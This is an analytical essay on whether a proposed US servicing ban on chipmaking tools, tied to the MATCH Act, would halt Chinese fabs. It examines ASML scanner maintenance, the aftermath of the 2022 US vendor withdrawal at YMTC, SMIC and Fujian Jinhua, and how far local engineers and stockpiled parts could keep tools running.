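# Would a servicing ban stop Chinese chip factories? Self-maintenance, spare parts and substitute tools

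## What a servicing ban would stop, and what each side expects

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips by passing silicon wafers through hundreds of steps on specialised machines, called tools. Five companies dominate the supply of these tools: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Together they hold 80 to 85% of the world market, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, Chris McGuire's written testimony to a House subcommittee (2025). A tool's maker, or vendor, normally maintains it in the customer's fab, so Chinese fabs rely on these companies for maintenance as well as for new tools.

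A servicing ban forbids vendors to repair, calibrate, update or supply parts for tools already installed in certain fabs. Unlike a ban on new sales, it affects the installed base, the foreign tools already working in China. The United States has applied such a ban to its own companies since October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan have mostly let their companies keep servicing tools there, and a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press them to stop this. The bill's supporters worry chiefly about Chinese fabs using older imported machines to make chips for artificial intelligence. Forecasts of a ban's effects range from a shutdown within a year to a manageable shortage of parts.

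### What vendors do inside a fab

Most of the argument concerns one machine, the immersion DUV scanner, which prints circuit patterns on a wafer with deep ultraviolet light shone through a layer of water. ASML also makes a more advanced machine, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, but the Dutch government has never licensed its sale to China. Chinese fabs compensate by multi-patterning, or printing one fine layer in several exposures. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres write in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that a modern 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on the older immersion DUV scanners.

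Preventive maintenance means cleaning, checking and replacing parts on a schedule, before they fail. The scanner's light source, for example, is a gas-filled laser that wears out with use, and replacing it takes at least one ASML engineer, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The laser comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in California, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. Calibration corrects the slow drift of lenses, sensors and moving stages. The wafer and the plate that carries the pattern must stay aligned to within a few nanometres while both accelerate rapidly, as McGuire describes. Overlay is how precisely one printed layer lines up with the layers beneath it. Poor overlay lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Multi-patterning leaves less room for error because a single layer depends on several exposures lining up.

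When a scanner develops a fault, a field service engineer employed by the vendor or its subcontractor diagnoses it inside the customer's fab. The engineer reads error logs, runs test exposures and may ask specialists abroad to examine the data remotely. Vendors also supply software updates to fix faults or improve speed or accuracy.

How often a scanner needs its vendor is less clear than the debate implies. ChinaTalk describes constant work by full-time staff stationed at the fab. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, cites one unnamed manufacturing expert who says ASML tools need maintenance by the company about every six months. The American Enterprise Institute repeats that figure but takes it from CNAS, so it adds no independent evidence. ChinaTalk and CNAS could both be right if resident staff handle daily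 upkeep and visiting specialists do the deeper jobs. The most important gap in the evidence is that nobody in the debate has published a list of the tasks that only ASML can perform.

An etch tool, which removes material from a wafer with ionised gas, wears differently. The gas erodes the rings and liners inside the chamber, so technicians regularly open it, clean it and fit new parts. The process still needs careful tuning afterwards. But an etch tool usually has several chambers and a fab owns many such tools, so one breakdown removes only a small part of total capacity. A fab has far fewer immersion scanners, and every advanced wafer passes through them many times.

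### The existing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted Americans and American companies from servicing any equipment at advanced Chinese fabs. For logic chips, "advanced" means the 14/16-nanometre generation or better; separate thresholds apply to memory. McGuire told Congress that American vendors responded by halting on-site and remote support at those fabs. The restriction depends on what the fab makes, so old American tools in an advanced fab lose vendor support just as new ones do.

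Dutch law works mainly through licences for particular ASML models. The government partly revoked a licence to ship two of the better immersion scanners, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). It has also required licences for a further class of immersion machine since September 2024, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Maintenance and spare parts for ASML's top immersion models need licences too. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the government would probably let those service licences lapse at the end of the year, as summarised in *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024).

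In November 2025 McGuire testified that allied vendors still kept staff on site to service tools at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of Huawei and of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. ChinaTalk reports that Japan still allows Tokyo Electron to service etch and deposition tools (deposition adds thin layers to a wafer) in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips.

### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced, defines servicing very broadly. The definition includes installation, calibration, repair, testing, software and firmware updates, training, troubleshooting and passing on good maintenance practice, whether in person or remotely. It would cover a Dutch engineer talking a Chinese technician through a repair by telephone.

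Two sets of controls would apply. One would cover certain machines anywhere in China, including every immersion DUV scanner, with an exception for existing foreign-owned fabs. The other would cover nearly all foreign equipment and parts at "covered facilities". These include any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, and any plant that belongs or once belonged to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, whatever generation of chip it makes. The bill adds Chinese toolmakers' plants to this list.

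American officials would have 150 days from enactment, extendable once by up to 90 days, to persuade allied governments to adopt matching controls. If an ally had not done so by then, the United States would impose the controls itself under the foreign direct product rule, through which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The rule can cover practically any scanner or etcher, because advanced tools contain chips and chipmakers use American equipment to make them. McGuire explains that the current rule exempts 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and the bill would in effect end that exemption for an ally that refused. The Act would expire after five years.

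The wording has since changed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, according to its notice, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Representative Baumgartner of Washington State offered a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Congressional leaders later agreed to add the measure to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed. The defence package had still not been published the next day.

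Faisal also reports that negotiators softened the servicing clause, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools instead of facing an outright ban. This change may be smaller than it sounds, because the original bill also required licences but told officials to refuse them. The effect depends on whether the final text keeps that instruction. Without it, an administration could approve most servicing, or approve routine work and refuse the rest. According to Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, some observers already expect Washington to grant licences, because a large disruption to Chinese chip output could push up prices worldwide.

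*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government objects to the whole approach and has called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the issue with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. Restrictions might still come if the bill fails in Congress, since both McGuire and Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argue that the Commerce Department could restrict allied servicing under rules it already has.

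### The forecasts

McGuire, who worked on these controls at the White House and the State Department, told Congress that without ASML's servicing China "likely could not continue to operate its DUV lithography machines." The case for this view is that a scanner's optics, laser, stages and software must work together with nanometre precision, and only ASML has the drawings, the diagnostic software and the repair history of the worldwide fleet. A fab may own a scanner for years without learning why ASML sets it up as it does. CNAS also says that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance, and that a ban would force China to divide a limited pool of lithography engineers between maintaining old machines and developing new ones.

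Later in the same testimony, McGuire makes a milder prediction, that restrictions on servicing "would likely cause China's existing advanced chip production capability to degrade." The two predictions differ because a fab can lose much of its capability while its scanners are still running, and the milder one needs much less evidence to support it. He gives no dates for either and was arguing for the policy, though that doesn't make him wrong.

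The most dramatic prediction comes from unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk, who suggest that all the advanced tools ASML and Tokyo Electron now service would be inoperable within a year, and would not work again once they went down. Bloomberg made a similar claim in an August 2024 story, which Quartz relayed and a SemiWiki forum user reposted. It wrote that withdrawing support could make "at least some" of ASML's machines inoperable as soon as the following year. CNAS also gives a period of one year, but expects the immersion fleet to "significantly degrade" in that time. None of the three attributes its claim to a named engineer. Bloomberg's prediction was not tested in 2025, because ASML's engineers stayed.

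It is still reasonable to argue that scanners would fail quickly. A scanner has many parts it cannot run without, so one broken part with no replacement is enough to stop it. If a few of these parts last about a year and only ASML can fit and calibrate them, much of the fleet could stop working at around the same time. Proponents of this argument have not published evidence for either condition.

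Zhang Guobin, a Chinese commentator on the chip industry, expects a slow decline instead. The size of the fleet gives this view some support. Faisal reports an estimate by the consultancy CTS that Chinese plants hold 343 immersion scanners. Fabs bought them in different years and run them at different rates, so their parts should wear out at different times. A fab can also cannibalise one machine for parts to keep others running. Capacity would then fall over several years, and managers could choose which products to protect.

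The ChinaTalk article predicts even less disruption. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their field service engineers for China locally, and the industry often hires such engineers through subcontractors. If the vendors left, these people would remain, probably on higher pay. ASML brings in staff from abroad for some specialised jobs, but the article says their absence probably wouldn't halt the fabs. Parts are the greater worry. The article calls the bill vague on whether, for instance, Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers once ASML could no longer service the scanner. The bill as introduced seems fairly clear, though, because it would prohibit shipments of almost any foreign part to a covered facility. The author's doubts about how strictly an administration would enforce that are reasonable. The article also says that if ASML's machines did become inoperable, advanced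 chipmaking in China might be finished for some years.

In 2024, Washington was already pressing the Dutch to end ASML's repair work, as Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported. Alan Estevez, who ran US export controls at the Commerce Department, said that year that there was no point in restricting routine servicing, only work on key components. His view makes sense if Chinese staff can do the routine work without help, because banning it would then cost the allies money and achieve little. The damage would come from withholding a short list of components and repairs that Chinese fabs could not manage themselves. A licensing system of the kind now under discussion in Congress could restrict those while allowing routine servicing.

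### Stopping, degrading and ceasing to grow

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because people use phrases like "cripple" or "keep running" for different results. Tools may stop, so that a fab can no longer make certain chips. They may degrade, so that they process fewer wafers or produce more defective chips. Or the existing tools may keep working while capacity stops growing.

Degradation is easy to underestimate. Uptime is the share of time in which a tool is fit to process wafers. The American Enterprise Institute puts the theoretical maximum for a common type of immersion scanner at about 2.4 million wafer passes a year, which assumes 275 wafers an hour without a pause. As a hypothetical example, such a scanner might have an uptime of 90% with vendor support and 75% without it.

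- At 90% uptime: 2.4 million × 0.90 = 2.16 million passes
- At 75% uptime: 2.4 million × 0.75 = 1.80 million passes
- Loss of output: 0.36 ÷ 2.16 = 16.7%, or about 17%

Across 343 scanners, a fall in wafer output to 83.3% of its former level is equivalent to switching off 57 of them, though every fab would still be open. This excludes any loss of yield. If worse overlay also cut the number of working chips per wafer by a tenth, the output of working chips would fall to 0.833 × 0.90, or 75% of its former level. A fab with spare scanner time would lose less, while one already running its scanners at their limit would lose the full amount.

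A loss on that scale would not necessarily reduce output of the AI chips that worry Washington. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could alone support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers, far more than Huawei needed for its AI processors. That is a generous upper limit, but if it is even roughly right, fabs could maintain AI chip output by making fewer other chips. A ban that only degraded the scanners would then raise costs across the Chinese chip industry while leaving AI chip production largely intact.

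Growth depends more on sales of new machines. McGuire cites figures from a congressional investigation showing that China bought those 90 scanners in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. At that rate, one year's purchases would more than replace the 57 machines in the example. A servicing ban would still affect growth, because the bill counts installation as servicing, and vendors' staff help Chinese fabs upgrade tools as well as repair them. Even if every existing scanner kept its present uptime, a fab would have to install, move and improve its machines without the vendors' staff who normally do this.

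### Where the forecasts part

Forecasts of a ban's effect depend heavily on how good a guide the American withdrawal of 2022 is. SMIC's most advanced plant kept producing after it lost all its American support, which looks like good evidence that Chinese fabs can manage alone. But McGuire argues that the plant kept going partly because allied vendors continued to supply and maintain its tools. No American company makes immersion scanners, so the 2022 rule did not remove the vendor of the machine that matters most here.

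The forecasters also differ on what expertise and parts would remain after the vendors left. ChinaTalk's author assumes that experienced engineers would stay in China and that some parts would be available through stockpiles, unauthorised suppliers or lenient enforcement. The prediction of a shutdown within a year holds only if most of those assumptions are wrong, or if local engineers haven't learned to do the critical repairs.

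The remaining uncertainty is Chinese substitutes, which are much further along in etching than in lithography. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etch and deposition tools to be at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though too few to replace a whole fleet quickly. Chinese immersion scanners were not ready for production in October 2026, according to Chiu, and The Next Web reports that analysts at the bank UBS expect China to make them in high volume in two to five years. An ASML fleet could cover that period if it lost a sixth of its output, but not if it stopped working within a year.

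## What happened after American vendors withdrew in 2022

The closest thing to a trial of a servicing ban began in October 2022, when American vendors withdrew their engineers from working Chinese fabs. The best-documented case is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) in Wuhan. YMTC is China's main maker of NAND flash, the memory that phones and data centres use to keep data when the power is off.

### YMTC loses its American vendors

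YMTC got more than 80% of its equipment from the United States and Japan in 2020, according to the executive who ran its supply chain, cited in South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker can't wean itself off US for now*. He said Chinese toolmakers had made progress in etching, cleaning and coating but could not replace everything.

Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began or prepared to pull their staff out of Yangtze Memory (YMTC) within about a week of the new American rules. Vendors' staff often help a fab fine-tune its manufacturing process, so YMTC lost advice as well as repairs. One of Bloomberg's sources thought YMTC could probably keep some production lines going on stockpiled components. By the end of the year Washington had also put YMTC on the Entity List, a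 trade blacklist that restricts American exports to a company, so for its American tools YMTC faced something harsher than a servicing ban.

YMTC's first problem was parts that wear out. In 2023 it was working with Chinese toolmakers, including a large one in Beijing, on replacements for components in its Lam machines, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties with domestic supplier*. These included electrostatic chucks, which use an electric charge to hold a wafer in place during etching or deposition. A chuck also helps control the wafer's temperature, so a copy that fits the machine may still heat the wafer unevenly and lower the yield. YMTC was also looking for foreign firms outside the United States to maintain its equipment. One person familiar with the effort feared that without local parts and maintenance, yields would gradually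 fall until the company's survival was in doubt. State investors had put $7 billion into YMTC that year, so it could pay for repairs and trial parts that an ordinary business might not have been able to afford.

By 2025 YMTC's fab in Wuhan was still running but showing signs of strain. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory-maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions* reports that Choi Jeong-dong of TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips and the chip industry, said YMTC could no longer expand its fabs because of American sanctions. TechInsights also said that the tools in Wuhan were showing their age, and judged that Chinese tools performed considerably worse than those of the market leaders. It expected new generations of chip to take longer to reach mass production, because YMTC would have to use research engineers to adjust production tools.

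Tom's Hardware also writes that "multinational" vendors had completely stopped servicing tools in Wuhan. This may refer only to American companies, since YMTC was seeking non-American maintenance firms in 2023 and allied vendors kept servicing other advanced Chinese fabs. If it also includes Tokyo Electron and ASML, YMTC has already operated under something close to a full servicing ban, and its survival is much stronger evidence that a fab can withstand one than most people in the debate assume.

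A year later YMTC looked much healthier. The consultancy Counterpoint put its share of world NAND shipments at 14% in the second quarter of 2026, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review*. That placed it third, behind Samsung (25%) and SK Hynix (22%). It was mass-producing chips with 267 layers of memory cells, and in 2022 it had been among the first companies to pass 200 layers.

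TechInsights put YMTC's share below 5% in the second quarter of 2025, but that figure and Counterpoint's 14% can't be measuring the same thing, so they don't show a collapse followed by a recovery. Counterpoint puts the growth in YMTC's shipments at 22% over the year. For that growth to have raised its share from 5% to 14%, world shipments would have had to fall by more than half during a shortage. If world shipments had stayed level, YMTC's share a year earlier would have been about 11.5%. TechInsights may have measured revenue, since YMTC sells mostly cheaper consumer products and Counterpoint ranks it only fifth by revenue.

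### What the prospectus adds

In August 2026 YMTC's parent company applied to list its shares in Shanghai and published a prospectus that gives its capacity utilisation, the share of production capacity that its fabs use. This was 94.42% in 2023, the first full year after the withdrawal, according to *长存控股第一季度净利润超300亿元，研发费用率低于行业均值* (郑, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It rose to 97.91% in 2025 and 98.02% in the first quarter of 2026.

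Those figures rule out a largely idle fab, but they could hide a good deal of damage. Suppose a line can process 100,000 wafers a month when its tools are in good order, and poor maintenance cuts that to 85,000. If the company now counts 85,000 as its capacity and processes 83,300, it can report utilisation of 98% even though it has lost about a sixth of its potential output. Uptime would be a better measure of the tools' condition than utilisation.

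YMTC lost RMB 19.2 billion in 2023, but the loss is weak evidence of how its machines fared after the vendors' engineers left. The world memory market was in a deep slump that year, and RMB 11.35 billion of the company's costs came from writing down the value of unsold stock, according to 中财网's *长江存储科创板IPO已受理* (2026).

Unit costs are a better clue, because rapidly falling yields or soaring repair bills would normally raise them. The average cost of a unit of NAND fell by 9.38% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with the whole of 2025, according to *日赚3.7亿、募资330亿碾压长鑫！长江存储IPO招股书里的“冰与火* (雅萱, Tencent News, 2026). But newer chips store more data on each wafer, and busier lines spread fixed costs over more output, so either change could have offset an increase in repair costs.

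The prospectus warns that worsening trade policy could disrupt purchases of key machines and spare parts. It ranks geopolitical friction third among its special risks, behind the need for continued heavy investment and a fall in prices, according to *长存控股闯关IPO*, an article in the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). The article concludes that money and prices are the more immediate threats to the company. That may be right, but companies selling shares have little reason to dwell on political dangers, so the ranking is weak evidence that parts are plentiful. Nikkei Asia's *YMTC parent seeks USD 4.9 billion Shanghai IPO on AI memory boom* notes that the prospectus does not address Washington's designation of YMTC as a Chinese military company, which YMTC is fighting in court.

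YMTC's parent plans to spend RMB 20.8 billion (about $3.1 billion) on upgrading its production lines, partly to raise yields and capacity, according to TrendForce's *YMTC Eyes Record RMB 33B STAR Market IPO Fundraising* (2026). Every memory maker tries to raise yields, so the plan doesn't prove that YMTC's are poor. 财经杂志 reports that the company also paid RMB 96.4 billion for long-lived assets between 2023 and March 2026. That sum covers much more than tools, but it means YMTC's output in 2026 did not come solely from ageing tools that the Americans left behind. Nikkei Asia reported in February 2026 that the company had begun its largest-ever expansion, which is hard to reconcile with Choi's claim that it could no longer expand.

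Sales figures say even less about maintenance, because a memory shortage lifted them so far. YMTC's average NAND price in the first quarter of 2026 was 172.72% above its average for 2025. A rough calculation separates price from volume:

- Average quarterly revenue in 2025: RMB 63.2 billion ÷ 4 = RMB 15.8 billion
- Revenue in the first quarter of 2026: RMB 47.0 billion, or 2.98 times as much
- Average price: 2.73 times as high
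- Implied volume: 2.98 ÷ 2.73 = 1.09

Revenue nearly tripled while the volume sold rose by roughly 9%. The estimate treats all revenue as NAND, which is nearly accurate for 2026, when NAND brought in 96% of it. At such prices a fab can scrap more wafers, pay heavily for scarce parts and still make a large profit.

### SMIC kept its scanner engineers

SMIC's experience matters more for AI chips, because the company makes logic chips and relies much more on immersion scanners. It had a 7-nanometre process before the withdrawal, and TechInsights found a chip made with it in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022. In August 2023, ten months after the American engineers left, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. Huawei sold the phone in large numbers, so SMIC was making more than samples.

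To supply chips for a mass-market phone, SMIC had to keep American etch, deposition and inspection tools working without American field service engineers. It evidently managed this well enough, which was a real achievement. KLA dominates the market for the machines that fabs use to find defects and measure overlay, and a chipmaker that can't trust its measurements will struggle to correct anything else. The phone's existence doesn't show how many wafers SMIC threw away to make each batch.

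Throughout this period, ASML's engineers maintained its scanners and Tokyo Electron's engineers maintained its machines. A Tokyo Electron engineer would not normally repair a Lam etcher, but because these vendors were looking after their own tools, SMIC could assign its best technicians to the American tools that had lost vendor support. It could also move some work from an American machine to a Japanese one that still had that support. A ban on allied servicing would remove both forms of relief.

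Foreign toolmakers also kept selling to China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in October 2025 that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of the five companies' combined sales. The total includes many fabs making older chips, so it does not show how much restricted plants spent. But SMIC and other companies with restricted fabs were among the toolmakers' important customers, and a company that can still buy tools can replace an unreliable machine instead of struggling to keep it running. The MATCH Act would restrict both sales and servicing for the companies it covers, so it could hurt them more than the 2022 withdrawal did, even if Chinese engineers performed just as well.

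### Why Fujian Jinhua stopped

One Chinese chipmaker did come to a halt after losing foreign support. Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed start-up building a fab for DRAM, a computer's working memory. In October 2018 the US government put it on the Entity List. The American company Micron had accused it of stealing memory designs, though a US judge acquitted Jinhua of criminal charges in 2024. Within days of the listing, American vendors withdrew their engineers. Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, also suspended joint development work with Jinhua. Jinhua's production plans stalled within months, before the fab reached mass production.

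Jinhua was much more exposed than YMTC or SMIC because its fab was new. When a tool arrives, the vendor's engineers assemble it, connect its gas, power and vacuum lines, and test it until it meets its specification. The fab's engineers then adjust hundreds of process steps until enough of the chips work. If the vendor leaves halfway through, the customer may not know whether a bad wafer comes from a faulty machine, a wrong setting or a flaw in the chip's design. An established fab has proven settings, years of maintenance records and often a second machine of the same type to compare with the faulty one. It also has chips to sell while it solves the problem.

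雅萱 draws a different lesson from Jinhua, that a latecomer must choose its technology carefully and respect patents. That lesson fits the case, since the original dispute was over designs. Jinhua also lost the partner that was developing its manufacturing process, so nobody can say how much of the failure came from the loss of servicing. Still, the case suggests that a ban would hurt new lines sooner than old ones. YMTC's current expansion should help test this, because the company has to bring new lines into production without American installers.

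### How much damage the output figures could hide

The evidence weighs heavily against a collapse within a year for etch and deposition tools. 3D NAND is a demanding test of these tools because YMTC must deposit hundreds of thin layers and etch narrow holes deep through the stack. Lam was one of its main suppliers, yet YMTC used over 94% of its stated capacity in 2023, which would have been impossible if losing the vendor made such tools unusable within twelve months. Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that YMTC had Chinese replacement parts in development, state money and perhaps Japanese engineers. But those advantages were enough to prevent a rapid shutdown, and the unnamed experts who predict one for Tokyo Electron's tools need to explain why they would not be enough there.

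NAND makers depend less on scanners than SMIC does, because they gain storage mainly by stacking more layers, whereas SMIC's 7-nanometre chips depend on multi-patterning. If ASML left, every immersion scanner in China would lose its vendor at once. In 2022, American vendors left a limited group of fabs, which could still turn to allied companies for some of their needs. A ban by all three countries would leave many more fabs competing for the same technicians and spare parts.

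The damage from the 2022 withdrawal is the gap between what YMTC produced and what it would have produced, with the same investment and in the same market, if its American vendors had stayed. Market share and profit cannot measure that gap. If YMTC's shipments would have grown by 40% in the year to mid-2026 instead of 22%, for example, its output would be 1.22 ÷ 1.40, or 87%, of what it could have been. That would be a loss of 13% in a year when the company rose to third place in the world. The 40% is invented, and the true figure could equally be 22%, which would mean that the withdrawal no longer had any effect on growth.

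To estimate the effect of losing American servicing, an analyst would need the uptime of YMTC's American tools before and after October 2022, and the number of working chips it got from each wafer. It would also help to know how long each new generation of chip took to reach a normal yield. Samsung's NAND plant in Xi'an would be a useful comparison, since it is also in China but Washington exempted it from the 2022 restrictions. If similar tools of a similar age ran for fewer hours or produced fewer good chips at YMTC's plant in Wuhan than in Xi'an, the gap would give a rough measure of how much difference American servicing made.

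## Local engineers, stockpiled parts and unofficial repair

If ASML's engineers stopped coming, Chinese fabs would need other people who can repair immersion scanners, as well as spare parts, and the people would probably be easier to find.

### Who would do the work

ChinaTalk's argument that the vendors' local engineers would stay in China has support from ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who says other technicians could take over the machines. He adds that a cut-off would push China to build its own maintenance system, and that the West would never regain the influence it lost as a result. 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports his remarks and cites a Bank of America estimate that a full ban on sales and servicing could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15%. Fouquet knows what the machines need better than almost anyone in the debate,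 but he also has a strong reason to tell Washington that a ban would fail.

China has many people who have worked on ASML equipment. The head of ASML's Chinese business said in November 2023 that the company would have close to 1,400 machines in China by the end of that year (Addison, 2023, *China's hoard of chip-making tools*). That total includes measuring machines and older types of scanner, and a technician who knows those is not necessarily competent on an immersion machine.

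*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that ASML's engineers would be hard to replace. A customer-support engineer at ASML trains for close to a year, moving between centres in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before working on a machine unsupervised. Some of the skill is hard to write down. In one account, an engineer caught a fault by feeling a barely perceptible distortion in a cooling hose. If the hose had burst, the whole machine would have stopped. Gilli and colleagues argue that this kind of knowledge is spread among thousands of people in many organisations, so an employer who hires a few of them gets only a fraction of it.

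They are writing about EUV, however, and chiefly about whether China could build such a machine and run it competitively. An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin some 50,000 times a second, and focuses the light with mirrors. An immersion DUV scanner uses a gas laser, glass lenses and a film of water, which makes much of the hardest EUV expertise irrelevant to it. Maintaining one should still take long training and diagnosis by feel, because it also has fast-moving stages, cooling circuits and nanometre tolerances. But Chinese engineers have been looking after DUV scanners for years, whereas ASML has never sold an EUV machine in China, so the person who knows how a healthy hose feels may well be a local employee who would stay after a ban.

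A rehired engineer would still be less useful than he was at ASML. He could no longer ask a specialist in the Netherlands about a fault he had never seen, or look up how colleagues fixed it in Taiwan. New recruits could not train at ASML's centres and would have to learn from whoever was left. ASML may also have limited what some local staff know. ChinaTalk cites an ASML job advertisement that requires applicants to be legally authorised to see technology controlled under US export rules, and says ASML may favour people who are immediately eligible.

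The fabs would also have to compete for the best engineers. Gilli and colleagues mention reports from December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build an EUV prototype. Those reports suggest that Chinese employers can recruit experienced engineers, but an engineer working on a prototype is not available to repair scanners at SMIC.

ASML's plan to open a repair centre in Beijing in 2025 could make a servicing ban less effective. Field engineers often just replace a faulty module, while specialists elsewhere find out what went wrong inside it. If Chinese staff learn to diagnose these faults, they could return some broken modules to use after a ban instead of throwing them away. They would still need replacement components and a way to test the repaired modules.

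### Jobs that need more than an engineer

How much servicing local engineers could do depends partly on what the work requires besides skill. ASML does not publish its service manuals, so the following is an inference from how scanners work.

Changing a filter, pump or hose mostly takes training and the right part. Replacing a sensor or control board often also takes the vendor's service software, because the engineer has to enter the new part's settings and check it against the rest of the machine. If that software requires a password or licence, a former ASML engineer may know how to do the repair but be unable to complete it. Lenses and precision stages are even harder to replace, because their makers use special equipment to measure tiny errors in each one at the factory, and the scanner corrects for those errors in use. A fab without the equipment or the measurements might fit a replacement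 that works but prints with poor overlay.

How quickly a ban took effect could depend on the machines' software. If ASML has to renew passwords or licences every few months, fabs could lose access to important functions even with ample spare parts and experienced staff. If the installed software keeps working, a lack of updates would matter much less in the first year or two. Fouquet's remark about other technicians taking over implies that access isn't an immediate obstacle, though he did not address access directly.

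Etch and deposition tools need fewer of the hardest maintenance jobs because they do not have to align one pattern with another. A fab can also try a new procedure on one chamber while the others keep running, which is much less risky than experimenting on a scanner.

### Warehouses and spare scanners

Chinese companies have been preparing for a cut-off for years. *Tech war*, Che's early 2023 report in the South China Morning Post, described a rush to buy equipment, parts and materials before the Netherlands and Japan tightened their rules. One source said a Beijing firm had "filled several large warehouses", partly with items that Washington did not restrict. Another, who bought Japanese products for Chinese customers, said some companies were ordering more than their production plans required.

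Both sources were anonymous, and the firm with the warehouses makes chip equipment, so it may have wanted the components to build new tools rather than repair foreign ones. Che also acknowledged that there was little hard data. Equipment imports were falling just before the reported rush. According to customs figures, China imported 4,789 machines in December 2022, 35.3% fewer than a year earlier.

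China bought $3.2 billion of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands between January and August 2023, 96.1% more than in the same months of 2022. Addison estimates that this was probably more than 100 machines, mostly older models, and argues that China was buying more than it could soon use. That may be true of some buyers, but import figures don't show whether a scanner has been installed. In autumn 2023, SMIC asked its suppliers to deliver faster so that it could increase production at plants already under way, which suggests that it wanted those tools for immediate use.

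McGuire says China bought 90 immersion scanners in 2024, which is about 26% of its whole fleet if the estimate of 343 is right. These machines are still fairly new, so parts designed to last many years should mostly have plenty of life left. But parts that last only a year wear out as fast in a new scanner as in an old one.

If a fab still had a scanner in its crate when a ban began, it could try to install the machine without ASML or take it apart for parts. Installation would be one of the hardest jobs a local team could attempt. Dismantling the scanner would yield a complete set of unworn parts, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. A fab short of one critical module might accept that cost.

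### What CXMT has in stock

Better evidence on parts comes from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. When the company applied to list its shares, the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked about its purchases and inventory, and CXMT published its answers in 长鑫科技 (2025). It said it had built up key materials beyond its normal reserves to protect its supply chain. The stock it had held for more than a year was mainly machine spare parts and quartz parts, which wear out in the chambers of some tools.

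CXMT counts spare parts as raw materials, along with chemicals, gases and blank wafers, and does not give a separate total for them. The table compares the company's stock of raw materials with its purchases of them, calculated from its five largest suppliers' sales to CXMT and their share of total purchases.

| Date | Stock of raw materials (RMB billion) | Purchases in the period (RMB billion) | Months of purchases in stock |
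|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| End of 2023 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| End of 2024 | 8.1 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| June 2025 | 8.0 | 6.1 (six months) | 7.8 |

CXMT's stock almost doubled in two years, but its purchases grew nearly as fast. The reserve hardly changed when measured in months of purchases, so the increase doesn't look like hoarding. This is an average by value, so CXMT could have had a two-year supply of some scanner parts and only a few weeks' supply of certain chemicals, but it is unlikely to have had several years' worth of everything. The company also told the exchange that old stock was only a small part of its inventory.

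CXMT's purchases from one supplier, identified only as "F", are more suggestive of stockpiling. CXMT bought RMB 464 million of spare parts from F in 2022 and RMB 1.01 billion in 2024. F was not among its top five suppliers in 2023 or the first half of 2025, so F's sales to CXMT must have been below those of the fifth-largest supplier, which were RMB 322 million and RMB 190 million in those periods. Purchases from F therefore more than tripled in 2024 and then fell steeply. This would fit a company stocking up before new restrictions, but it would also fit the opening of a factory, and CXMT was starting production on its second line in Hefei in 2024.

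Other chipmakers may hold more or less. A fab that expected to lose ASML's support would have good reason to buy extra scanner parts and not disclose the purchases.

### Making the stock last

Suppose a company has 100 scanners, each of which uses up one of a certain part every year, and 150 spares in its warehouse. Without new supplies, the spares would last 18 months.

- With all 100 scanners running: 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5 years, or 18 months

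If the company retires 20 scanners at the start and strips them for parts, the other 80 need only 80 parts a year. The retired machines also provide 20 half-worn parts, which together last as long as 10 new ones.

- With 80 scanners running: (150 + 10) ÷ 80 = 2 years, or 24 months

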